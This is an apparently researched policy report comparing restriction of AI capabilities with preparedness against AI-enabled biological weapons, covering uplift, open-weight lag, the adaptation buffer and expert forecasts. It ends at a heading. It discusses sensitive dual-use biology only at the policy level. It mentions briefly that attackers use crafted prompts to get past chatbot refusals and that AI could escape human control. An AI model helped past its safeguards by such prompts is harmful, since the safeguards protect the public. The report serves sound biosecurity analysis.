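# Preparing for AI-Enabled Biological Threats: Forecasts, Tabletop Exercises and Emergency Plans Compared with Restriction

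## AI, biological weapons and the choice between restricting and preparing

A biological weapon is a bacterium, virus or toxin used deliberately to sicken or kill people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, forbids states to develop or stockpile such weapons, and most others who tried to make them failed because the work is difficult. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make it easier. Some chatbots now answer virology questions better than most virologists, and since 2025 researchers have used AI to write complete genomes for simple viruses. The same tools speed up work on vaccines and drugs, so an outright ban would slow that work.

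Analysts describe the danger in terms of uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a task with an AI system than with other resources, such as an internet search. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), narrows the term to a person's ability to cause biological harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that measuring this directly could break national laws or the weapons treaties. Researchers therefore usually test harmless stand-in tasks, and they disagree about what the results imply.

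Governments and companies can respond in two ways. Restriction keeps dangerous AI capabilities, data or materials from would-be attackers, through measures such as refusals built into chatbots or checks on who is buying synthetic DNA. Preparedness covers the forecasts, exercises, stockpiles, detection systems and plans put in place before an event to limit its damage. Few people propose doing only one, but they disagree about which deserves priority and how long restriction can last. "Restriction" is used here for keeping a technology from spreading because "containment" can also mean stopping an outbreak.

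### Chatbots, agents and design tools

"AI" in this debate covers two different kinds of software. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn mainly from text. They gather scattered information, explain it at the reader's level and suggest why an experiment went wrong. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological parts. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins.

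An untrained person gets little from a design tool alone. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's public database and could make little of the entry. A chatbot could explain the terms, but much work remained. More than 50 specialists met in Washington in June 2025 to discuss these risks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), many of them said that chatbots may lower the barrier for people with little training, while design tools may extend what a skilled team can attempt.

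AI agents blur the distinction between AI that novices can use and tools built for experts. An agent is a language model that plans a task with many steps and operates other software to complete it, so it could operate an expert tool on a novice's behalf. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents can handle the first interactions with biological tools. They did not treat this as proof that agents can design anything dangerous, and called for targeted tests of design ability. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects that agents may increasingly coordinate several tools across a whole research project.

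Restriction also works differently on chatbots and biological design tools. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A design tool processes sequences and structures and cannot assess the user's purpose, so it has no basis for refusing. Many design tools are also free to download. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Its researchers examined 57 leading tools closely and judged 23% to have high misuse potential; 61.5% of those were fully open source. That is about eight tools out of thirteen, a small sample for a general claim, but anyone can copy those eight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another survey, which found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 biological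 AI tools.

### From intention to response

Biosecurity specialists often break an attack into a chain of steps. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a version by the researchers Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, which runs from a malicious or misguided intention to release into the target environment. Adding the defenders' side gives seven stages.

| Stage | Where restriction acts | Where preparedness acts |
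|---|---|---|
| Intention | Barely; police and intelligence services do most of the work | Strong defences may make an attack look pointless |
| Planning | AI companies refuse dangerous requests and check who uses their strongest tools | Barely |
| Acquisition | DNA makers check customers and orders; laboratories guard their stocks | Barely |
| Production | Laboratories control access to equipment and staff report odd behaviour | Barely |
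| Release | Too late | Clean indoor air and protective equipment reduce infections |
| Detection | Too late | Biosurveillance, the continuous monitoring of patients, wastewater, air or genetic data, picks up the outbreak |
| Response | Too late | Officials carry out plans and distribute medical countermeasures: vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests |

The measures in the right-hand column depend on work finished years before any release, and they can fail too. BioWatch, the US programme that samples city air for biological agents, has raised so many false alarms over natural microbes that officials lost trust in it.

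An attacker has to get through every stage before being detected, so small changes at individual stages compound. Suppose an attack needs five independent steps and the attacker has a one-in-ten chance at each, which makes the overall chance one in 100,000. If AI raises the chance at two of those steps to one in two, the overall chance becomes one in 4,000, or 25 times higher. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses similar reasoning, citing Sandberg and Nelson, to argue against the view that a tool matters only if it changes the whole outcome by itself. By the paper's own subjective judgement, ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins, could ease four of seven steps. The same arithmetic helps defenders, because a check that stops half of all attempts at one step halves the overall chance, and a step that stays nearly impossible keeps it near zero however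 much easier the others become.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies the method to a single scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. The model multiplies estimates of how many people have the skill, how many would escape detection, how many would try in a given year and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. Righetti puts the present yearly probability at 0.15%. Without added safeguards, it rises to 1.0% if AI enables an extra tenth of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also gives competent advice on operations. In that case the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the probability only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable are less likely to try than trained biologists. The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to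 about 13%. The model is more useful for showing where people disagree than for estimating the probability.

### Why few attacks have succeeded

Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. A lack of skill alone cannot explain why attacks are so rare, since American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences. Few people have both the training and the wish to kill.

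Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, and later al-Qaeda both started biological weapons programmes. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that such groups made elementary errors, including working with the vaccine strain of a pathogen instead of the dangerous one. Aum did produce a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members never worked out how to release the sarin as planned, and a better-run attack might have killed hundreds.

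States have gone much further. The Soviet Biopreparat programme very likely produced transmissible viruses, including smallpox, in very large quantities, so the science has been within reach of a determined government for decades.

The record's implications for AI are unclear. Moulange thinks a current chatbot could help a group avoid some of the documented mistakes. Batalis answers that there are too few cases to tell whether lack of knowledge has held attackers back. Better chatbots change little if the main limit has been that few people want to carry out such attacks. But if the main limit has been competence, the reassuring history is a much weaker guide to the next decade, because it comes from a period when competent help was hard to find.

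### What AI can do in biology in late 2026

The leading AI models now score higher than specialists on written tests. SecureBio, a non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about why a particular laboratory experiment failed and often include a photograph. Virologists who answered questions only in their own areas of expertise scored 22.1%, and the best model of early 2025 scored 43.8%. In April 2026 a model was released that, in SecureBio's pre-release evaluation (2026), had beaten every expert score on the organisation's knowledge tests. That July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed the GPT-5.6 family as "High" in biological and chemical risk, the level at which the company requires extra safeguards.

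The knowledge AI provides translates most readily into practical help when the work is done on a computer. In a 2026 study by Chan and colleagues, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. The gain in laboratory work has been much smaller. A randomised trial with 153 novices, using models from mid-2025, found no significant improvement in completing the tasks.

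AI design tools have also advanced quickly. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (2026), King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They used a well-studied phage as the template and tested nearly 300 designs, 16 of which worked. In *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*, Kovac (2026) explains that the phages killed strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the original phage, which makes them a possible treatment for drug-resistant infections.

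This work is still a long way from a human pandemic. The new phages share more than 90% of their sequence with known ones, and the team had kept viruses that infect people out of the training data. Chan and colleagues note that no published study has yet taken an AI-designed human pathogen from design to laboratory validation, and a working genome does not necessarily produce an organism that spreads between people and makes them ill. It is unclear how long this gap will last. Allison Berke of the research institute RAND told Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses* (2026), that researchers cannot say whether early signs of viral design ability would mean full ability within a year or six months.

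Several physical obstacles remain. An attacker needs a laboratory, equipment, regulated materials and usually synthetic DNA, along with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing experiments. Designs also have to be built and tested, because many that look good on a screen fail in reality. But *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that, for proteins that bind a chosen target, the share of AI designs that work has risen from about one in a thousand in 2022 to half in 2025. Fewer failures mean smaller teams and lower costs. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes the physical bottlenecks as still important but weakening.

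### How far experts disagree

At one extreme, some biologists expect AI to add very little to the threat of biological weapons. According to Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, they think virus design is so hard that AI will not surpass the best humans, and that an attacker would need so much rare expertise that production is not feasible. Some of them, such as Claus Wilke, have worked on designing synthetic viruses, so ignorance of the technology does not explain their view. At the other extreme are people who expect AI to surpass human intelligence and invent a pathogen deadly enough to end civilisation.

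Most experts who advise governments stand somewhere in between. Kaelber thinks current tools already let moderately skilled people change some properties of existing viruses, but cannot invent new viruses from scratch or replace the biological supply chain. A RAND study describes the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Moulange is more alarmed. He rejects the common saying that nature is the worst bioterrorist, because engineers routinely improve on nature in other fields, and he worries about what AI could add to a state programme. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, an international group of scientists who met in London in April 2026 also warned that improving AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

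These positions do not correspond neatly to a preference for restricting or preparing. Kaelber takes AI seriously but still concludes that defence depends mainly on being able to counter pandemics of known viruses. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, wants AI companies to leave infectious-disease microbiology out of training data, but he also told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

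### What harm reduction means here

Some advocates of preparing call their approach harm reduction, a term from public health. In the 1980s Amsterdam, and then other cities, began giving sterile syringes to people who injected drugs. The organisers of these needle exchanges accepted that drug use would continue and tried to reduce the spread of HIV and hepatitis through shared needles. The programmes cut HIV transmission without drawing more people into drug use, as critics had feared they would.

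For biological threats, harm reduction means accepting that someone will attempt misuse and acting to make it rarer, smaller and less deadly. Judging policies by how many people get hurt, rather than by how well a prohibition holds, carries over well, as does acting before the underlying problem is solved. Harm reduction is also broader than preparedness because it includes preventing attacks. Someone who doubts that anyone can keep powerful AI from spreading may still want strict checks on synthetic DNA, since those make attacks rarer whatever AI the attacker has.

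The analogy with needle exchange is weakest on cooperation. People who inject drugs mostly want to avoid HIV, so they come for the clean needles, whereas an attacker wants to cause harm and will look for whatever the defenders have missed. Preparedness therefore has to serve potential victims, through vaccines, cleaner air and faster detection, and offers the attacker nothing. Drug injection also happens every day in small, separate events, so a health department can see what works and adjust. Biological attacks are too rare for that, though natural outbreaks provide some practice. Partial success is also less adequate against pandemics, because a defence that stops half of all engineered pandemics could still leave millions dead, while a needle exchange that prevents half of all infections is a success.

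That last difference is the strongest reason to put restriction first for as long as it works. How long it works depends on how long a dangerous capability takes to spread from a few companies' best models to models that anyone can download. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval the adaptation buffer.

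## The argument that restriction cannot last

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) proposes the adaptation buffer as an alternative to long-term restriction. Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, here means restricting the AI models themselves. Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind it. She agrees that AI with advanced coding and science skills could make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, that governments cannot yet reliably stop them, and that one successful attack might kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the usual conclusion that only a strict regime to stop such models from spreading can manage the danger. She thinks such a regime would fail and would take away a good deal of people's freedom.

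### Why a given capability gets cheaper

The best AI model at any moment costs more to train than its predecessors did. But once one developer has reached a certain level of performance, the cost of reaching it again drops steeply as chips improve and engineers find more efficient methods. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

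Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and that the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds every year. At first, a regulator has to watch a handful of companies. After four years the cost is about $1.2 million, and the regulator has to watch thousands of firms and universities. After eight years the cost is about $15,000, and the regulator also has to watch any individual who could pay that much.

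Toner therefore separates two kinds of policy target. Knowing how close companies are to superhuman AI is a "frontier target", for which a government needs to follow only the largest training runs, which few organisations can ever afford. Stopping a novice from making smallpox is a "fixed-capability target". Smallpox stays just as deadly as models improve, so the government has to control every model above the dangerous level, and there are more of them each year.

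For comparison, she imagines a history of nuclear weapons in which a small bomb takes less and less uranium to make. Inspectors could at first guard large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive every year and would catch less. Real bomb-making never got easier in this way, which is partly why nuclear nonproliferation has worked as well as it has.

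Toner limits the argument to misuse by terrorists and similar groups. She thinks export controls on chips cannot stop someone from running eight of them in a basement, but could still reduce the number of actors able to build the huge clusters that frontier models require. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because it has no experience with that problem.

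Her distinction leaves more room for restriction than the title of her essay suggests. Helping someone make a known pathogen and helping someone invent a new one are separate capabilities, each with its own buffer. By the time models that run on laptops have the easier capability, the harder one may exist only in a few companies' models, where restriction still works. A government could keep restricting the newest and most dangerous capability indefinitely, provided it had defences ready for each older one as it spread.

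### What nonproliferation would involve

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the plan that Toner criticises. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They warn that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, and propose three kinds of control.

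- **Compute security:** governments track where advanced AI chips go, partly through features built into the chips' firmware, so that rogue actors cannot collect them.
- **Information security:** companies protect the weights of dangerous models, the parameters that make up a trained model, against theft and leaks.
- **Safeguards:** companies build in technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

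They also oppose releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. A company that publishes weights cannot take them back or see what people do with them.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think biology favours the attacker, which gives them a reason to put preventing attacks ahead of responding to them. A contagious pathogen spreads without further effort from whoever released it, while defenders have to identify it, develop a vaccine or drug, manufacture millions of doses and persuade people to take them.

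Toner does not object to any of the three controls as part of a wider strategy, but she argues that all of them become less effective over time at restricting a given capability. Tracking large shipments of chips does little once a few chips are enough to reach that capability. Guarding one company's weights does not stop another developer from training an equivalent model, and safeguards protect the public only while the model stays on servers that its maker controls.

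The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Toner read the strategy as a plan to stop the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. In the April 2025 edition, however, Hendrycks and colleagues end their chapter on nonproliferation by calling the policy a temporary measure that allows time to build resilience. Toner also reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want something modest, such as delaying open releases by a year or two while defenders catch up. She suspects that some of them worry more about AI takeover but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. As a result, she thinks, they appear to demand permanent controls that they do not want.

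People still disagree about how much intrusion a delay is worth. Someone who expects good defences within two years can accept fairly harsh controls for that long. But there is no obvious date for lifting the controls for those who doubt that defence will ever have the advantage in biology, so Toner's point that controls become more burdensome and less effective over time applies in full.

### Resilience as the main defence

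Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also oppose nonproliferation, but they start from a view about how technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

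Many forecasters reject the premise. The AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress, disputes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and the claim that strict speed limits apply to AI progress. That dispute matters less for biological weapons than for jobs, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares.

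In the same essay they define resilience as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. They argue that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, the AI model, and that one breakthrough in cheaper training could make it fail. A country that had relied on restriction would then have no other defences against the new threat. Resilience spreads out the defences so that no single failure removes them all.

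Kapoor and Narayanan also expect controls to escalate. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get around, yet controlling them has still taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and the basic techniques are public. A government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps online access to capable closed ones, and then license each release. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop.

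Two American precedents show government reaching for controls that were too broad. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. These precedents are weaker evidence about pandemics, because neither bomb-making instructions nor encryption could cause harm that spreads from person to person.

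Kapoor and Narayanan want to address the physical steps of a biological attack through better screening of synthetic biology orders, tighter tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps in these controls. They would also use AI to judge how risky new compounds are. Toner offers her list as a sketch because she is not a biosecurity expert. It also starts with synthesis screening, then adds broad-spectrum antivirals, a universal flu vaccine, factories that can scale up quickly, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring.

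Screening and tracking are themselves forms of restriction, so much of the disagreement is about whether to restrict AI models or physical materials. Restricting materials has one clear advantage, since people still have to obtain synthetic DNA and suppliers can check who is asking for it, whereas a model may run on a laptop.

By late 2026, advocates of resilience had become more emphatic about the pace of AI but kept the same policy advice. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Because they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want defences beyond nonproliferation and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They write that resilience is the most neglected part of the portfolio and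 must become central. At RAND, Jackson (2026) makes a related case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* for putting resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy.

### How long the buffer lasts

Toner's buffer opens when forecasters can clearly see a dangerous capability coming and closes when that capability is widely available. She names two ways to lengthen it: better forecasts, and limited restriction that postpones wide availability. This gives a simple condition. A defence that takes D months to build is ready in time if

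F + L + R ≥ D

where F is the warning that forecasts give before the capability appears in the best models, L is the lag before open-weight models catch up, and R is the extra delay that restriction adds. All four are in months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a very recent estimate of L. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, took the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, and the gap was 93 days.

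If a defence takes 18 months and L is 3 months, F and R together have to supply the other 15. With no warning, restriction has to provide all 15, which would keep open-weight models 18 months behind the best closed ones, six times today's gap. With a year's warning, restriction has to provide only three months. The table shows how much restriction has to provide if forecasters give six months' warning.

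| Time to build the defence (D) | Open-weight lag (L) | Needed from F and R together | Needed from restriction if F is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | None |
| 18 months | 3 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 18 months | 9 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 36 months | 3 months | 33 months | 27 months |

The value of D is only illustrative. A government can buy masks much faster than it can build a vaccine factory, so each defence needs its own calculation.

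The estimate of L also depends on how one measures it. Raschka found a gap of 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and that gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have already seen.

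Not everyone who downloads a leading open model can run it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series, needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, and the best open model that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the top one on a general index. The lag is therefore longer than three months for an attacker with one machine, unless the attacker can rent servers.

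None of these figures measures skill in biology. An open-weight developer who left virology out of the training data might produce a model that lags much further behind on dangerous tasks than on general ones. L is zero for the many biological design tools that are free to download. It is also zero in practice if attackers can use prompts to get past a closed model's safeguards, since they need not wait for an open one.

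National rules can do little to lengthen the lag. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December 2026, according to Raschka, so China leads in open-weight models. A US ban on open releases would have left L at three months. If only Chinese developers had stopped, L would have been about six months. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which is partly advocacy for open models.

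The same figures also give supporters of restriction some reason for hope. Toner's picture of dangerous AI in every basement describes where the process ends. For now, the open-weight lag depends on a small number of companies that train very large models and then choose to give them away. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could cover most of those companies and might add many months to R. The gain would be temporary, because falling costs would eventually bring in too many other developers.

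### Fast progress and short delays

Toner does not claim that the buffer will always be long enough. She is pessimistic about humanity's chances if AI advances so quickly that several new misuse threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption, international crises and possibly a loss of control over AI. The timing condition helps explain her pessimism, because several defences would compete for the same officials, laboratories and factories, which would raise D for each just as F shrinks.

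She also describes a case in which the buffer disappears because researchers discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable. No company could withhold the new capability, because people would already have the weights. Only defences built earlier, or designed to work against any pathogen, would help.

Toner values the present arrangement, in which companies keep their best models private and open equivalents follow after a lag, and she favours limited efforts to extend it. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and their essay with Bommasani adds that slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time. So all of these writers want R to be greater than zero. Toner argues that R cannot grow without limit, and that the months it provides are wasted unless someone uses them to build defences.

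### Slow defences and a single failure

Physical defences take longer to deploy than software fixes. A company can send a security fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine needs trials, factories, cold storage and people willing to take it. Much of the evidence that the Knight First Amendment Institute essay offers for resilience comes from computer security, where defenders absorbed earlier shocks such as self-spreading worms by paying people to report flaws and by testing software automatically. Programs that find flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems, an advantage that a health ministry does not have over a virus. Kapoor and Narayanan's thesis that organisations change slowly also weakens their case, since defenders are organisations and attackers may be a few people.

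One reply is that defenders can use the best models while attackers are limited to older ones. Toner thinks this works to some extent, for example in designing vaccines against viruses engineered with weaker AI, but she treats it as only one part of the strategy. Faster design shortens D only if design is the slow step.

A better reply is that governments should start early because defences are slow to build, and that many can be built without knowing what the threat will be. Masks and clean indoor air work against any respiratory virus, and a broad-spectrum antiviral may work against a whole family. Governments can start on these today, without waiting for a forecast. Attackers also need physical materials, so controls on those materials can slow them while the slower defences catch up. Governments have a poor record of building such defences quickly.

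The possibility of a single catastrophic failure is harder to answer. Computer security improved because companies learned from the damage each worm did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this transition was painful and that attackers briefly had the advantage. An engineered pandemic might not leave a chance to learn. Toner agrees that one attack could be catastrophic, so she cannot reply that society will adapt after the first few attacks.

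Her argument instead implies a comparison between restriction and preparedness. Restriction can fail too, and its failure does the most harm in a country that has prepared nothing else. The effects of the two approaches also multiply. If restriction halves the number of attacks and preparedness halves the deaths in each, expected deaths fall by three-quarters. A critic can accept this and still put restriction first, since half of a pandemic's deaths may still be millions.

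Missing the deadline would mean a period of higher risk, not certain disaster, and the total added risk would depend on how long that period lasted. If AI help raises the yearly probability of a deliberate epidemic to 1.0%, as in Righetti's model, a defence that arrives six months late would add about 0.4 percentage points of risk. At the top of Righetti's range, the same delay would add more than six points. People can reasonably accept a short gap in protection if they believe the lower figure, but those who believe the higher one will want restriction to last until the defences are finished.

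### Preparedness as an excuse

Promises of preparedness can also serve as a reason to do nothing. An AI company that wants to release a powerful model can praise resilience at no expense to itself, because other people have to build it. Kapoor and Narayanan list the lack of costs to AI companies as an advantage, but it also means that health agencies and taxpayers pay while the companies that create the risk keep the revenue. Under restriction, a regulator can name the company that broke a rule, but it is much harder to say who failed when hundreds of hospitals, states and agencies share responsibility for preparing.

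Kapoor and Narayanan themselves supply some of the evidence for this objection. They call American resilience policy underwhelming. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame a government with too many veto points, where agencies struggle to work together and a presidential order looks like the only way to get anything done. Restriction appeals to officials partly because it needs fewer people to cooperate.

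They answer that the remedy for weak government is to improve it. Restricting AI companies will not repair the agencies that would have to respond to a pandemic, and those agencies will face other technologies later. Restriction can also make officials complacent if they assume that the dangerous models are out of reach. Toner responds that anyone who finishes her essay thinking there is plenty of time has misunderstood it, and that each buffer calls for several ambitious, large-scale projects.

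So far governments have not acted with that urgency. In 2025 Toner judged that forecasters could already clearly see AI helping novices to make known pathogens, so the buffer for that capability had begun. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help. About 18 months later, roughly the period in the worked example, Kapoor and colleagues still described resilience as the most neglected defence. Months of warning count towards F only if somebody starts building defences when the warning comes.

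## Expert forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The largest forecasting study of AI and biological weapons mostly supports restriction. People who doubt that restriction can last, however, often recommend better forecasting, because early warning gives governments time to build defences. The study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), was run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them. It asked 68 people how likely a human-caused epidemic was in 2028, how much particular AI capabilities would raise that chance, and how much two safeguards would then lower it.

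### The July 2025 study

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of highly accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The experts were faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, researchers at think tanks and people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of the 46 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work.

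Everyone forecast the same event, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Covid-19 caused roughly 20 million excess deaths, about 200 times that threshold, while no terrorist group has come close to it. "Human-caused" can also include a laboratory accident. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues say so explicitly about a nearly identical question from a later survey.

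The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%. Williams and colleagues then described thirteen capabilities that AI might have by early 2026 and asked for a new forecast assuming each one. The median rose to 1.5% in the scenario where an AI model matches the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Several other capabilities had effects of similar size, and the superforecasters answered much as the experts did.

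In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, slightly lower than for the written test. This is odd because a world where half of non-experts can make a virus is surely more dangerous than one where AI passes a test. The gap between the two medians is small and may be chance. But some respondents may have relied on a general figure for "AI is now dangerous" in very different scenarios, so the answers are better evidence that risk would rise than of how much each capability would raise it.

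### How conditional questions work

In a conditional question, the respondent supposes that something is true and then estimates the chance of the event. The difference between the conditional forecast and the baseline reflects more than the direct effect of the condition. A forecaster who learned of a high exam score would infer that AI was advancing faster than expected, in other skills as well, and the 1.5% includes the effect of that wider progress.

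The baseline and the conditional forecasts also have to fit together. If p is the chance that AI reaches the capability in time, and q is the risk of an epidemic if it does not, then

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × q

Since q cannot be below zero, anyone who held both median views must have put p, the chance that AI would match the virologists by early 2026, at no more than 20%. Most respondents did expect the milestone after 2030, but an OpenAI model had reached it by April 2025.

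A forecaster who stood by both numbers should then have raised their estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different mix of forecasters, the median for 2028 was still 0.3%. These forecasters may have thought the test was a poorer guide to danger than the earlier group had assumed. They may also have missed the news or paid little attention to it. The survey does not show which of these explanations apply, so it would be wrong to say that experts now put the risk at 1.5%.

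### A 68% cut

The study also asked experts how two safeguards would change their forecasts in the influenza scenarios. The first would require AI companies to keep the weights of their leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get past a model's refusals. Under the second, major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check customers and orders. In the scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the two safeguards together lowered the median expert's forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the baseline. The result was nearly the same when AI enabled only a tenth of non-experts.

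The safeguards cut the forecast risk by 68%, from 1.25% to 0.4%, and removed almost nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the baseline. If each such epidemic killed 2.5 million people on average, the figure in Righetti's model of lone attackers, expected deaths would fall from about 31,000 a year to 10,000. To do as well without reducing the number of epidemics, a response system would have to cut the average toll by 68%, from 2.5 million to 800,000.

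That comparison is rough, partly because of the 100,000-death threshold. If three equally likely outbreaks would kill 150,000, one million and ten million people, a response system that halved deaths in each would keep the smallest below 100,000, so it would no longer count as an event. Good preparedness would therefore reduce the forecast probability as well as the deaths in each epidemic. If it kept a third of outbreaks below the threshold, it would need to prevent only about 52% of deaths in the rest to match the safeguards, assuming the remaining outbreaks were of average size.

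There are other reasons not to lean on the exact figure, and they pull in different directions.

- Safeguards may mainly stop unskilled attackers. If the epidemics that remain come from states or capable groups and are deadlier, the safeguards prevent less than 68% of deaths.
- Preparedness also saves lives in natural pandemics, which the question leaves out.
- The 68% compares one group median with another. It is not the median of the cuts that individual experts expected, which could be larger or smaller.
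- Forecasters presumably assumed today's response capacity when they gave 1.25%, so the 68% would have to come from improvements on it.

Even with generous allowance for all this, the forecasts support restriction. Both safeguards are forms of restriction, and the respondents thought that together they would cancel most of the added danger. The published summaries give no matching estimate for vaccines, masks or faster detection, so the study cannot show that preparedness would do worse. Someone arguing for preparedness from these numbers would have to claim either that it could also achieve a cut of about two-thirds, or that governments could not put the safeguards in place.

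The second argument has some force. The 0.4% forecast assumes that the leading models are all closed, which an American rule would not achieve while Chinese companies lead in open weights. The study's summaries report the combined effect of the two safeguards, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain with screening alone. The forecasts also cover only 2028, so they fit Helen Toner's view that restriction can work for a time but offer little evidence about her doubts over the longer run.

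### The 2022 tournament

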